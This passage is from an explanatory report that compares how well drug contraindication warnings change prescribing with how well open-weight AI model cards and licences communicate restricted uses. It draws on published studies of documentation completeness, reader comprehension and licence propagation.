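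Two European studies also looked at overlapping use of cisapride and contraindicated drugs. *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands* (De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues, 2002) covered 1994 to 1998 and had funding from Janssen. *Co-dispensing of contraindicated medications in patients using cisapride in Italy* (Staniscia, Romano and colleagues, 2006) covered 1997 to 2000, a period that included a 1998 warning bulletin from the Italian health authority.

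| Study | Unit counted | What made it contraindicated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smalley and colleagues | Patients who received cisapride during a year | Any drug or illness that the label ruled out | Down about 2 percentage points at each site |
| Guo and colleagues | Cisapride prescriptions | An overlapping contraindicated drug | Down 30%, in relative terms, after June 1998 |
| De Bruin and colleagues | Days on cisapride | Any of six interacting drugs on the same day | Up from 40 to 63 per 10,000 days, but down from 85% to 55% of the number expected |
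| Staniscia and colleagues | Patients who received cisapride during a year | An overlapping contraindicated drug | 4.99% in 1998, 5.15% in 1999 |

The two American results are compatible because overlapping drugs were a small part of the problem. *Coprescribing and Codispensing of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Jones, Shannon and colleagues, 2001), a later analysis of the patients in Guo's study, found that only 3.4% of cisapride prescriptions overlapped with a drug that the label ruled out at the time. Smalley's much higher figures also count patients with illnesses that the label ruled out.

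As an invented example, suppose 260 of 1,000 cisapride users have a contraindication. For 40 of them, the only contraindication is taking an interacting drug, and the other 220 have heart disease or another contraindicated illness. If doctors avoid 30% of the drug combinations and change nothing else, the 40 falls to 28 and the total falls to 248. A researcher counting only the 40 could report a 30% drop, while one counting all users with a contraindication could report hardly any change, from 26% to 24.8%.

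Interacting drugs are probably also easier to avoid. A doctor can often choose a different antibiotic for a week, whereas a patient with heart failure has to give up cisapride altogether. Guo's study suggests that doctors or pharmacists avoided more of the dangerous combinations after the warnings, but Smalley's suggests that most contraindicated use continued, which matters more for deciding whether cisapride could stay on sale.

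In the Dutch study, De Bruin and colleagues estimated how many days of overlapping use chance alone would produce, given how common each drug was in the general population. That expected number more than doubled, largely because doctors had begun to use the antibiotic clarithromycin against a stomach bacterium. Doctors and pharmacists seem to have avoided many of the extra combinations, but not enough to offset the growth, so cisapride users spent more of their time at risk than before the warnings. Overlapping use with the antifungal ketoconazole almost disappeared. But fluconazole, another antifungal contraindicated with cisapride, became more common among cisapride users than chance would predict. The researchers suggest that some patients may have switched to it from antifungals that had drawn earlier warnings.

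### Fewer prescriptions or better-chosen patients?

A warning can reduce the number of people who take a drug without reducing the share of users who should not take it. Suppose that 1,000 people take a drug and 300 of them have a contraindication. If a warning cuts use by 30% in both groups, 90 people avoid the risk, but 210 people who could have taken the drug safely also stop taking it. The share of users with a contraindication is still 30%. With better-targeted use, this share would fall because doctors would stop prescribing to the 300 and keep prescribing to the 700.

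Cilostazol shows both kinds of change. It helps people whose poor circulation makes their legs hurt when they walk. In 2013, on the European Medicines Agency's recommendation, its label gained new contraindications, including a heart attack within the previous six months, and doctors received letters about them. *Effectiveness of risk minimization measures for the use of cilostazol* (Castellsague, Poblador-Plou and colleagues, 2018) compared people who started the drug before the change with those who started it in 2014. Total use fell in all five databases studied, including by 57% in Catalonia. The table shows the share of new users who had a contraindication.

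| Database | New users in 2014 | Newly listed heart conditions, before and after | Contraindications already on the label, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 104 | 1.5%, 1.0% | 10.0%, 8.7% |
| Aragon, Spain | 367 | 1.7%, 0.3% | 6.2%, 5.5% |
| Catalonia, Spain | 771 | 3.0%, 0.9% | 39.1%, 51.5% |
| Sweden | 149 | 5.2%, 2.7% | 12.2%, 12.1% |
| Germany | 430 | 11.6%, 10.7% | 51.8%, 54.7% |

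Castellsague and colleagues concluded that the measures had worked, and the newly listed heart conditions did become rarer in every database. But the 2014 figures for the United Kingdom and Aragon represent only about one patient each. The older contraindications, such as heart failure and severe kidney disease, were much more common. Their share fell slightly in two databases, stayed level in one and rose in two.

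In Catalonia, about 2,500 people a year started cilostazol between 2009 and 2012, of whom roughly 990 had one of the older contraindications. In 2014 the number was about 400. Far fewer people were at risk, although the drug was going to a less suitable group of patients. This is a good result for a regulator counting injuries, but it is not evidence that doctors applied the contraindications.

### Varenicline and montelukast

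Many studies of warnings measure only total use. Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, went on sale in 2006. FDA issued a first safety notice about suicidal thoughts and aggressive behaviour in November 2007 and a public health advisory in February 2008, and added a boxed warning in July 2009. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) studied the effects in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* using an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards.

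In the year after the advisory, quarterly prescriptions in Medicaid fell by 38%, from 109,308 to 67,761. In the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which treats US military veterans, the number of quarterly users fell by 69%. Both drops came before the boxed warning, so the warning cannot have caused them. VHA use fell by a further 18.5% in the year after the FDA added the boxed warning.

A large trial in 2016 then found that varenicline did not significantly increase psychiatric side effects compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and FDA removed the boxed warning that December. Desai and colleagues estimate that 20,544 more VHA patients would have stopped smoking if use had stayed at its 2008 level, and that the lost opportunities may have led to 454 deaths. They accept that the figure for deaths is speculative, as it combines quitting and death rates from other groups of patients.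 A British study with two years of follow-up found no difference in mortality between users of varenicline and nicotine replacement. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since varenicline is more effective than the alternatives.

Montelukast, an asthma and allergy drug, received a boxed warning about psychiatric effects in March 2020. In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2017 to 2022, which covered roughly 600,000 to 750,000 patients with asthma in the months they report. Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not taking montelukast started it each month. That rate dropped by 1.7 per 1,000, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. The share of patients taking the drug fell gradually, by about 5% in two years, so most existing users probably continued.

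The warning coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted medical care. But the researchers found that use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs continued to rise, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation for the fall in montelukast use. It is unknown whether patients benefited, because studies disagree on whether montelukast causes psychiatric effects, and evidence of causation is lacking.

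Montelukast use declined across age groups and levels of asthma severity, and the researchers suggest that FDA may struggle to target such a warning at particular patients. However, the warning's firmest restriction was for hay fever and similar allergies, where doctors were to prescribe the drug only to people whom other treatments had not helped. For asthma, it advised doctors to decide case by case. Because the study was of patients with asthma, it cannot show how well doctors followed the restriction for allergies.

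### When warnings affect the wrong patients

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) systematically reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug classes. Advice to monitor patients more closely, for example with laboratory tests, had no large or lasting effect. Advice against combining drugs usually worked, but slowly. When FDA advised against a drug for one group of patients, use fell in that group and in others. AHRQ, the US agency that funded the review, describes these falls in its summary, *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, as often large in the targeted group and modest in patients not at risk.

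Antidepressants are the most serious example. From 2003, the FDA warned that they might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, explains that the warnings were meant to make doctors monitor young patients more closely. Instead, antidepressant treatment fell by 20% to 50% in the better-designed studies, according to Patient Care Online (2024). Adults' use also fell, according to UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), although the early warnings were not about them.

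Three of the studies in the 2024 review also found increases in proxies for suicide attempts, such as drug poisonings, or in suicide deaths among young people. The reviewers consider other events at the time to be the main threat to this conclusion. Untreated depression plausibly contributed, but the evidence that prescribing fell is much stronger than the evidence that the fall caused deaths.

### Which warnings get a larger response?

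No study in this literature randomly assigned doctors to different warnings, so claims about what makes a warning effective rest on comparisons between cases that differ in several ways. The studies also differ in design. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a bladder drug, notes that simple before-and-after comparisons ignore existing trends and may overstate a warning's effect, and that studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

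Specific instructions seem to help. Dusetzina's review found this across many drugs, and in cisapride's case the clearest falls involved interacting drugs that a doctor or pharmacist could look up. Two British warnings about antipsychotics for people with dementia allow a closer comparison. In 2004, an urgent letter to all prescribers told them not to use two named drugs for behavioural symptoms and to review patients already taking drugs of that type. A 2009 bulletin with a limited circulation asked prescribers to weigh the risks carefully. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) followed 87 Scottish practices and found that prescribing dropped immediately by 5.9 percentage points after the letter. After the bulletin, it did not drop immediately but declined gradually over the next two years.

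The Scottish figures cover only patients in the group at risk, so they are good evidence that the letter reduced use in the right patients. They don't show how much of the reduction was due to the wording and how much to the wider circulation. Specific wording is also not enough by itself. UChicago Medicine reports that advice to monitor patients on antipsychotics for diabetes did not change glucose testing, perhaps because it meant extra work for doctors.

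Publicity probably strengthens doctors' response to a warning, but it may also extend that response to patients the warning doesn't cover, as with antidepressants. For varenicline, newspaper reports and a congressional hearing put pressure on the VHA, which repeated the warnings and required doctors to assess suicide risk before prescribing. Desai and colleagues think these steps explain why use fell further there than in Medicaid, but their data cannot separate the effect of the publicity from that of the new rules. A boxed warning is unlikely to attract much attention without publicity, since 626 drugs have one (Bindel and Seifert, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*).

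Doctors also cut back on a drug faster when they have something else to prescribe. In the VHA, use of nicotine replacement rose by 32% as varenicline use fell. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* found that use of the diabetes drug fell most among patients taking it alone and least among those on three or more drugs, for whom a replacement may have been hard to find. But doctors do not always switch when alternatives exist. Many Dutch patients still received clarithromycin and fluconazole with cisapride, although they could have taken other drugs instead of those two.

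The most direct evidence of better-targeted use comes from checks by someone other than the prescriber. Jones and colleagues found that the same doctor wrote both prescriptions in only half of the contraindicated pairs, but the same pharmacy dispensed both in 89%. Pharmacists were therefore well placed to notice the danger, though they evidently did not stop these pairs from being dispensed.

McMullin, Reichley and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of a web-based clinical information system on cisapride drug interactions*, tested a computer system that issued a second alert when staff overrode the first. Dangerous combinations fell from 9.0% of cisapride orders in the two years before the system to 3.1% in the two years after, and their average duration fell from 4.1 days to 1.6. The study had no comparison group, and cisapride's label had also changed in 1995, so the alerts may not account for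 the whole drop. Still, the relative drop was about twice the one Guo and colleagues found after the June 1998 label change and letter.

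## What do open model cards say about restricted uses?

Nearly all widely used open models have a model card, but most lack an acceptable use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 85.0% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had what the researchers call safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

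### What does a keyword count measure?

Chae and colleagues looked for safety information by searching the cards for words linked to 12 kinds of risk, taken from a guide to generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Information security was the most common, with at least one keyword in the documentation of 288 models. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks were second with 256 models, and harmful bias was third with 183.

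The first two numbers are probably too high. The word "capabilities" is on the list for both information security and CBRN risks, so a card that advertised a model's "coding capabilities" would count towards both. "Environment" counts as a mention of environmental impact even in installation instructions, and "synthetic", which is on the list for abusive content, often describes training data.

Gao and colleagues used a different set of keywords to find documents about ethics, and checked a sample by hand. Of 243 Hugging Face cards that their expanded list flagged, 88 (36%) had nothing to do with ethics. For example, "private" matched the phrase "private discussion channel". They then dropped the two worst keywords.

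A keyword search can also miss real restrictions. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) quotes a developer's warning that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool", which contains none of Chae's keywords. The 75.2% appears to come from the same keyword search, so it is only a rough guide to how many cards discuss risks, and it does not count restrictions on use.

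The figure for acceptable use policies is firmer, but it depends on whether Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models is counted. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would raise the share of models with a policy from 21% to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense for this question, since a deployer who read only the documents released with the model would not learn that the policy exists.

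Chae and colleagues also compared the restrictions that apply to Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five sets cover harm or infringement of rights, breaking the law, and deception. DeepSeek's also covers military use, and Stable Diffusion's covers some medical and legal uses. Most of these are prohibited uses, so an honest deployer can learn little from them about where the model is likely to fail and has to get that information from the card.

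### Are popular models better documented?

Within the top 500, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many keywords, while Qwen's had few.

All 500 models were already popular, so this result does not show that popular and obscure models have equally good cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a much wider range of 66,909 Hugging Face models. The median card was 451 words long for the most-downloaded tenth of models and about 230 to 240 words long for the bottom 80%.

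An older study, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023), also found little difference among popular models. It assessed 132 model documents, including 50 Hugging Face cards for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month. The cards of the 100 most-downloaded models were not significantly more complete than those of the next 270. Popular models seem to have longer cards than obscure ones, but a deployer choosing between two popular models cannot use download figures to guess which has the better card.

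A longer card may just contain more code examples, not more restrictions. Wu and colleagues did not measure the two separately, so they looked more closely at 18 popular cards. Twelve had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

### How many cards tell deployers what to avoid?

Several studies have looked directly for restrictions or limitations in model cards. In the largest early study, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, and that share was falling over time. By comparison, 74.3% had a section on training.

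Liang and colleagues found that 8.1% of completed uses sections in model cards mentioned unsuitable or malicious uses. This percentage excludes the many cards that had no such section. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 44.6% of completed uses sections mentioned such uses, and 39.0% of cards had a limitations section.

Two newer studies give very different figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) classified the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn each model's documentation into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of what is known about a model.

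| Study | Documents examined | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies | Situations in which not to use the model | 32% |
| Gao and colleagues | 265 documents that discuss ethics | Out-of-scope uses | 27% |
| Gao and colleagues | The same 265 documents | Potential misuse | 21% |
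| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 Hugging Face cards | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | Technical limitations | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues recorded 87 mentions of out-of-scope uses and 82 of misuse, but some documents contained several mentions. The percentages correspond to about 71 and 56 documents, respectively. The percentages would be lower for open models in general, because the researchers had already removed documents that did not discuss ethics.

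The studies in the table sampled different models and counted different things, so their figures do not show a trend. Mamirov and colleagues' 60% includes cards that mention out-of-scope uses only superficially. Erfan and colleagues' 16.7% may be too low. Their software found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which cannot be right, since Bhat and colleagues found such statements in more than half of their documents. The software probably missed many limitations as well.

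Differences between groups in Erfan and colleagues' data may be more reliable than the overall rate. The software found technical limitations described for 49% of models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, but only 7% of models with neither. Developers who publish research may be more used to writing about weaknesses.

Developers also describe intended uses more often than unsuitable ones. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. Nearly all ten stated intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. Four of the five cards that earlier researchers had singled out as good examples told users how to reduce risks. None of the other five, which belonged to models trending in early 2025, did so. Ten cards are too few for precise estimates, but the larger study by Bhat and colleagues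 found a similar gap between intended and unsuitable uses.

When a card lists no restrictions, a deployer can't tell whether the developer looked for problems and found none or never looked. Drug labels partly avoid this ambiguity because a manufacturer with no known contraindications must still include the section and write "None". Doctors also know to look in section 4. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings, so a deployer may have to read the whole card to be sure a restriction is absent.

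### Copied warnings and general advice

Many existing warnings are copied. Gao and colleagues found many identical ethics-related paragraphs in different documents. They grouped near-duplicates and analysed only one document from each group. Even then, 21 documents shared a stock sentence about research into bias in language models.

Copying a warning can be reasonable when a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular task), because the new version may well keep the original's biases. But further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, and Chae and colleagues warn that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions. A copied warning could therefore be accurate for the original but too mild for the new model. A deployer cannot tell from the wording whether anyone tested the new version.

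Most warnings are also brief. Gao and colleagues found that 75.3% of the documents that discussed risks in a model's behaviour only mentioned them, while 18.5% gave examples and 6.2% reported test results. About half of the 265 documents discussed such risks, so about eight reported test results for them.

Concrete advice on reducing risks was almost as rare. About 28% of the 265 documents included suggestions for downstream developers, and roughly a third of those, about 26 documents, gave specific steps. The card for StableBeluga-13B, a language model, recommends "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications", which leaves developers to work out what to test. The card for Salesforce's CTRL, another language model, suggests screening the model's inputs and outputs, which a deployer could start work on straight away.

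Chae and colleagues found the same problem in cards from 2026. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested it or under what conditions it failed. Deployers can't tell from such a warning whether the model is likely to generate harmful content in their product.

### Can a deployer check whether a restriction applies?

A drug contraindication names a condition that a doctor can check and a known harm. Restrictions on models can be judged the same way, by whether deployers can tell if their use is covered and whether the developer gives evidence. Naming a safer alternative also helps, since doctors cut back on a drug faster when they have something else to prescribe.

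The table applies these tests to five restrictions. The first, second and fifth come from cards in Liang and colleagues' 2022 collection. Puhlfürß and colleagues describe the third, which is from the card for FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that was trending in early 2025. Bhat and colleagues report the fourth, which is from the card for Nvidia's PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images. The answers cover only the wording that the researchers quote or describe, and other parts of a card may contain more evidence.

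| Restriction | Could a deployer tell whether it applies? | Evidence or reason | Safer alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production use, commercial or not, is "currently not intended" | Usually | None | None |
| "Not designed for critical decisions", or for uses that materially affect someone's livelihood or wellbeing | Only in clear cases | None | None |
| Not for fact-checking | Usually | None | None |
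| May not work as expected if objects are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden or cut off, or in dark conditions | Yes, though "dark" is imprecise | Names the conditions, but gives no error rate | None |
| May leave out the end of texts longer than 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) when summarising | Yes | Names the specific failure | None |

The ban on production use is easy to apply, because a charity that puts the model on its website knows that this is production use. But the ban covers harmless and dangerous products alike, and the charity cannot tell from it whether the developer found a fault or did not test the model for this purpose.

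The restriction on critical decisions is harder to apply. Suppose a landlord wants to use the model to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. A gas leak clearly affects a tenant's wellbeing and a dripping tap usually does not, but the model has to read each message before anyone knows which it is. A tenant could reasonably disagree with a landlord who reasonably considers the sorting routine office work.

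PeopleNet's limits are the closest of the five to a contraindication. A shop owner who wants to count visitors with a ceiling camera can measure how large people appear in a few test images and move the camera if they are too small. But the card cannot show how much a missed person matters, because that depends on the use. In a shop, the count would be slightly wrong, but in a warehouse the same error could lead a forklift to hit someone. A contraindication already includes a judgement that the risk outweighs the benefit, while PeopleNet's deployers have to make that judgement themselves.

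The two restrictions in the table that are easiest to check are about inputs, which a developer can test before release. Restrictions based on what is at stake are harder to write because the developer does not know who will use the model or for what. They are also common, with critical tasks accounting for about 53% of the out-of-scope discussion that Gao and colleagues found.

Such restrictions could still be more precise. The personality classifier's card, which names employment, education and legal matters, is already clearer than a general reference to critical decisions. A developer could be more specific still and write, "Do not use this model to reject job applicants without human review." An employer would know whether it was breaking this rule, even though the rule contains no measurement. The developer would still need to explain what had gone wrong in testing, or admit that nobody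 had tested the model for this use.

None of the restrictions in the table includes an alternative. Drug contraindications generally do not either, but doctors are trained to know what else treats the disease, and many deployers have no similar training. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a card template in which developers are asked to suggest more suitable models, where they exist, for out-of-scope uses.

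Chae and colleagues propose a template that would help with evidence by recording how the model responded to testers' harmful requests, how large the test was and when it took place. However, it lists out-of-scope uses separately, with no field linking each use to a test result. For the landlord, the most useful entry would state how often the model had marked urgent repairs as routine and name a model that did better.

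## Do developers read and follow the restrictions on models?

A precise restriction only helps if developers read it. Surveys of how many people read drug labels are common, but there seems to be no similar survey of developers and model cards. A few researchers have watched people read model cards or measured what happened after a card improved. Others have traced models into finished software to see whether the licence terms were carried over.

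### What do readers take from a model card?

For the most detailed study, *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts in fields such as finance, insurance and education. The analysts used machine learning at work but had no degree-level training in it. Each thought aloud while exploring a real Hugging Face card for a sentiment analysis model, which judges whether a sentence is positive or negative.

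Almost half of the analysts could not say correctly what the model did, while over 90% of participants in the lovastatin research understood which condition the drug treated. Only 20 analysts took part, so the true share among such readers could be quite different, but misunderstanding a model's basic purpose is clearly not rare among them.

Part of the trouble was that the information was spread over two cards, one for DistilBERT, a general language model, and one for the version fine-tuned for sentiment analysis. Two analysts thought both versions did sentiment analysis, and another mistook the training dataset for the model. Readers who don't realise there are two models have no reason to check whether a warning about one also applies to the other.

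Some analysts also had trouble with the warnings. One took "bias" to mean overfitting, where a model matches its training data too closely to work well on new data, and did not connect the word with discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses were important but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" A third said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if the card took a lot of effort. These individual remarks show how people can misread a card, but not how often they do.

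Crisan and colleagues also showed the analysts a redesigned card with plainer language, a short summary and ways to try out the model. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. They always saw it second, after a demonstration, so already knowing the model may explain some of the improvement. The redesign helped much less with the restrictions. Only four analysts said that its features for examining ethically difficult cases could prompt discussion, and unintended uses remained hard to grasp.

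Developers who build products with open models may understand cards better than these analysts did. In an earlier part of the study, ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics all doubted that a non-expert would understand an ordinary card, but one called it "fantastic for an engineer". Another said that some people read documentation only when they have a problem. A developer with that habit might never look up the restrictions on a model that seems to work.

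### Do developers do better?

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which people used the risk sections of ordinary model cards. The studies were mainly meant to test a new kind of report, which software compiles from other model cards and records of AI incidents.

In the first study, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking their manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot. They used an ordinary card for one model and the new report for the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the ordinary card 3.75 and the new report 4.17 for explaining risks clearly, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was larger for advice on reducing risks, with 3.08 for the ordinary card and 4.08 for the new report.

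These developers evidently felt they understood ordinary cards fairly well. But they may have overrated their understanding, as patients tend to do with medicine leaflets, and Rao and colleagues did not quiz them on what the cards said. The study also can't show how many would have rejected the model after reading its card, because the task was to ask for approval.

The second study came closer to a real decision. It asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company. One task was to subtitle broadcasts, and the other was to describe photographs. Participants first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about an incident in which a similar model had failed, and risk information about both models, and could change their choice.

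After reading the risk sections, 76% of developers with the ordinary cards and 82% with the new reports switched to the other model, a difference of about two people. The incident alone might have caused much of the switching, because everyone read about it at the same time as the risk information, so these rates may overstate how seriously developers take warnings. Rao and colleagues had also picked models of similar quality, so that neither was the right answer. Switching therefore shows that people reacted to what they read, not that they applied a restriction correctly.

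Other recent studies have mostly measured what readers like. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred restructured cards to ordinary ones for quick comprehension in 58 of 62 comparisons. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), developers rated a short card at 67 out of 100 for usability and a longer report at 59. They also did better work with the card, but it covered the risks and benefits of particular AI uses, not the limits of a particular model.

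Bhat and colleagues gave 16 data scientists a tool that prompts them to fill in each section of a model card, and found that these card writers considered ethical concerns more deliberately. This fits Ghassemi's argument that having to disclose something makes developers more careful.

### Do better cards change how many people download a model?

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of model cards by adding them to models already on Hugging Face. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

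The researchers uploaded the new model cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

| Group | Models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First batch, new cards | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| First batch, comparison models | Not given by batch | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
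| Second batch, new cards | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Second batch, comparison models | Not given by batch | No significant change | Not given |

The first batch did no better than the comparison models, while the second did much better. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, and a holiday should affect the comparison models too. Across both batches, with each model weighted equally, the average increase is about 12%. But the batches were so similar, and their results so different, that this average is a poor guide to how a new card would affect another model.

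Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that people followed the restrictions. Suppose people download a model 1,000 times a week, including 100 times for a use that the new card warns against. After the card appears, weekly downloads rise to 1,290. If downloads for every use grew by the same proportion, 129 would now be for the warned-against use. But if the card prevented 50 of the original 100 downloads and attracted 340 new ones for suitable uses, the total would also be 1,290, with only 50 for the warned-against use.

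Download counts don't show whether developers follow a model's restrictions. A successful restriction could even reduce downloads, since some people would rightly decide that the model was not for them. Studies of drug warnings have the same weakness when they count only total prescriptions.

### What happens to licence terms in finished applications?

If a developer builds an application on a model but leaves the model's restrictions out of the application's documents, someone who adapts the application may never learn of those restrictions. This is a little like throwing away a medicine carton and having no warnings to consult later.

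Three recent studies have traced licences along this chain. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of models with those of the applications that use them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked for copyright notices. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined chains of software, language models and datasets.

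| Study | What the researchers checked | Result | Does it concern use restrictions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links between a model and an application | 35.5% had conflicting licences | Mostly |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Applications built on models whose licences restrict use | 0.4% kept a licence of that kind | Yes |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | 2,104 links from models with complete licence documents | 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice | No |
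| Wang and colleagues | Chains from 12,180 software projects | 52% had at least one licence conflict | Only in part |

For the 2025 study, the researchers searched GitHub for Python code that named any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, then checked that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They found about 136,000 repositories (folders of shared code) that did. In 85% of the conflicts they found, the model's licence restricted its uses but the application had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use.

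The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which licences Jewitt and colleagues treat as compatible. Most of it comes from their legal assumption that an application must include the terms of a use-restricted model, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they applied the compatibility rules behind an EU licensing tool, only 3.2% of the links were in conflict, and rules from an earlier study of model reuse gave 1.1%. They argue that these older rules don't account for the restrictions in AI licences, which is a good reason to prefer their own.

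Suppose a programmer writes a short script that summarises news articles with one of Meta's Llama models and publishes it under the permissive MIT licence. The script names the model but doesn't include it, so anyone who runs the script has to get the model separately, under Meta's terms. The MIT licence covers the programmer's own code, and summarising news is a harmless use. This is a conflict under the 2025 study's rules, but code that only calls a model may not need to carry the model's licence. The case for a conflict is stronger if the programmer distributes a copy or a modified version of the model.

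A repository could include Meta's full licence and acceptable use policy and still contain a tool for harassing people, which the policy forbids. A licence comparison would not detect this violation. A missing licence is evidence that the developer did not pass on the restrictions, but it is not evidence that anyone broke them.

A lost restriction can cause harm later. A company that finds the news script might see the MIT licence and assume that it can use everything the script needs for any purpose. It might then adapt the script for a use that Meta prohibits, partly because Meta's terms were missing.

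The 2026 study helps explain why developers leave terms out. It covered models under three common permissive licences, which allow any use but require anyone who redistributes a model to keep its licence text and copyright notice. Only 132 of 4,077 such models (3.2%) included both, so most developers had nothing complete to copy. Even when both were available, only 121 of 2,104 links kept the copyright notice, though the search may have missed notices that developers had reworded.

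Keeping a copyright notice takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from using the model, so developers would gain almost nothing by removing one on purpose. When a notice is missing, the cause is probably habit or oversight, and the same may be true of many missing use restrictions. Most application developers knew how to document their own licences, since 74% of applications in the permissive group had both the full licence text and a copyright notice. They seem to have been less careful about the models their applications depended on.

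Wang and colleagues' 52% is even less specific to use restrictions, because it includes missing licences and technical differences between ordinary open-source licences. Their more useful finding is that some developers read the terms and find them confusing. Questions about licences made up 21% of 171 licence-related discussions on the pages of language models, compared with 4% of 337 for ordinary software projects. Half of the discussions about models were unresolved after two years, so a developer who asked whether a use was allowed might have had to decide without an answer.

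The researchers also reported 60 licence conflicts to the affected projects. By the time the study appeared, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8. Some developers will therefore correct a conflict once someone points it out, but those who did not confirm the other 49 may have disagreed, been indifferent or abandoned the project.

### Is there evidence that people deploy open models for restricted uses?

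There are reports of individual violations. Rao and colleagues quote an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, about people who allegedly used Meta's original LLaMA model to make sexually explicit chatbots for role-play that included rape and abuse. This looks like a prohibited use, but the quoted entry does not specify which terms the chatbots' makers had accepted.

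Hospitals' use of Whisper, an open-weight speech-to-text model from OpenAI, is a clearer example of a use the developer warned against. Whisper sometimes invents words, particularly during long pauses, and the subtitle task in Rao and colleagues' study was based on an incident of this kind. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using a Whisper-based tool to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients, although OpenAI had warned against using the model in "high-risk domains". Nabla, the company behind the tool, said it knew about the invented text and was working on the problem.

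Nabla therefore knew about the flaw that makes such a use risky, much as many doctors know that a prescription is off-label. A clearer card would probably have made little difference. Nabla had also fine-tuned Whisper on medical language, so it could argue that OpenAI's warning about the original model did not fully apply to its own version. The analysts who confused DistilBERT with its fine-tuned version had overlooked this distinction between original and fine-tuned models, which Nabla could use to justify going ahead.

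Some users deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as easier with open-weight models than with models that stay under their developer's control.

Cases like these cannot show how common restricted uses are. The database held 649 incidents in March 2024, covering AI systems of all kinds, and some entries do not name the model. People are also more likely to report a use that causes visible harm. If a landlord ignores a warning about critical decisions and the model sorts every repair request correctly, nobody has a reason to report it.

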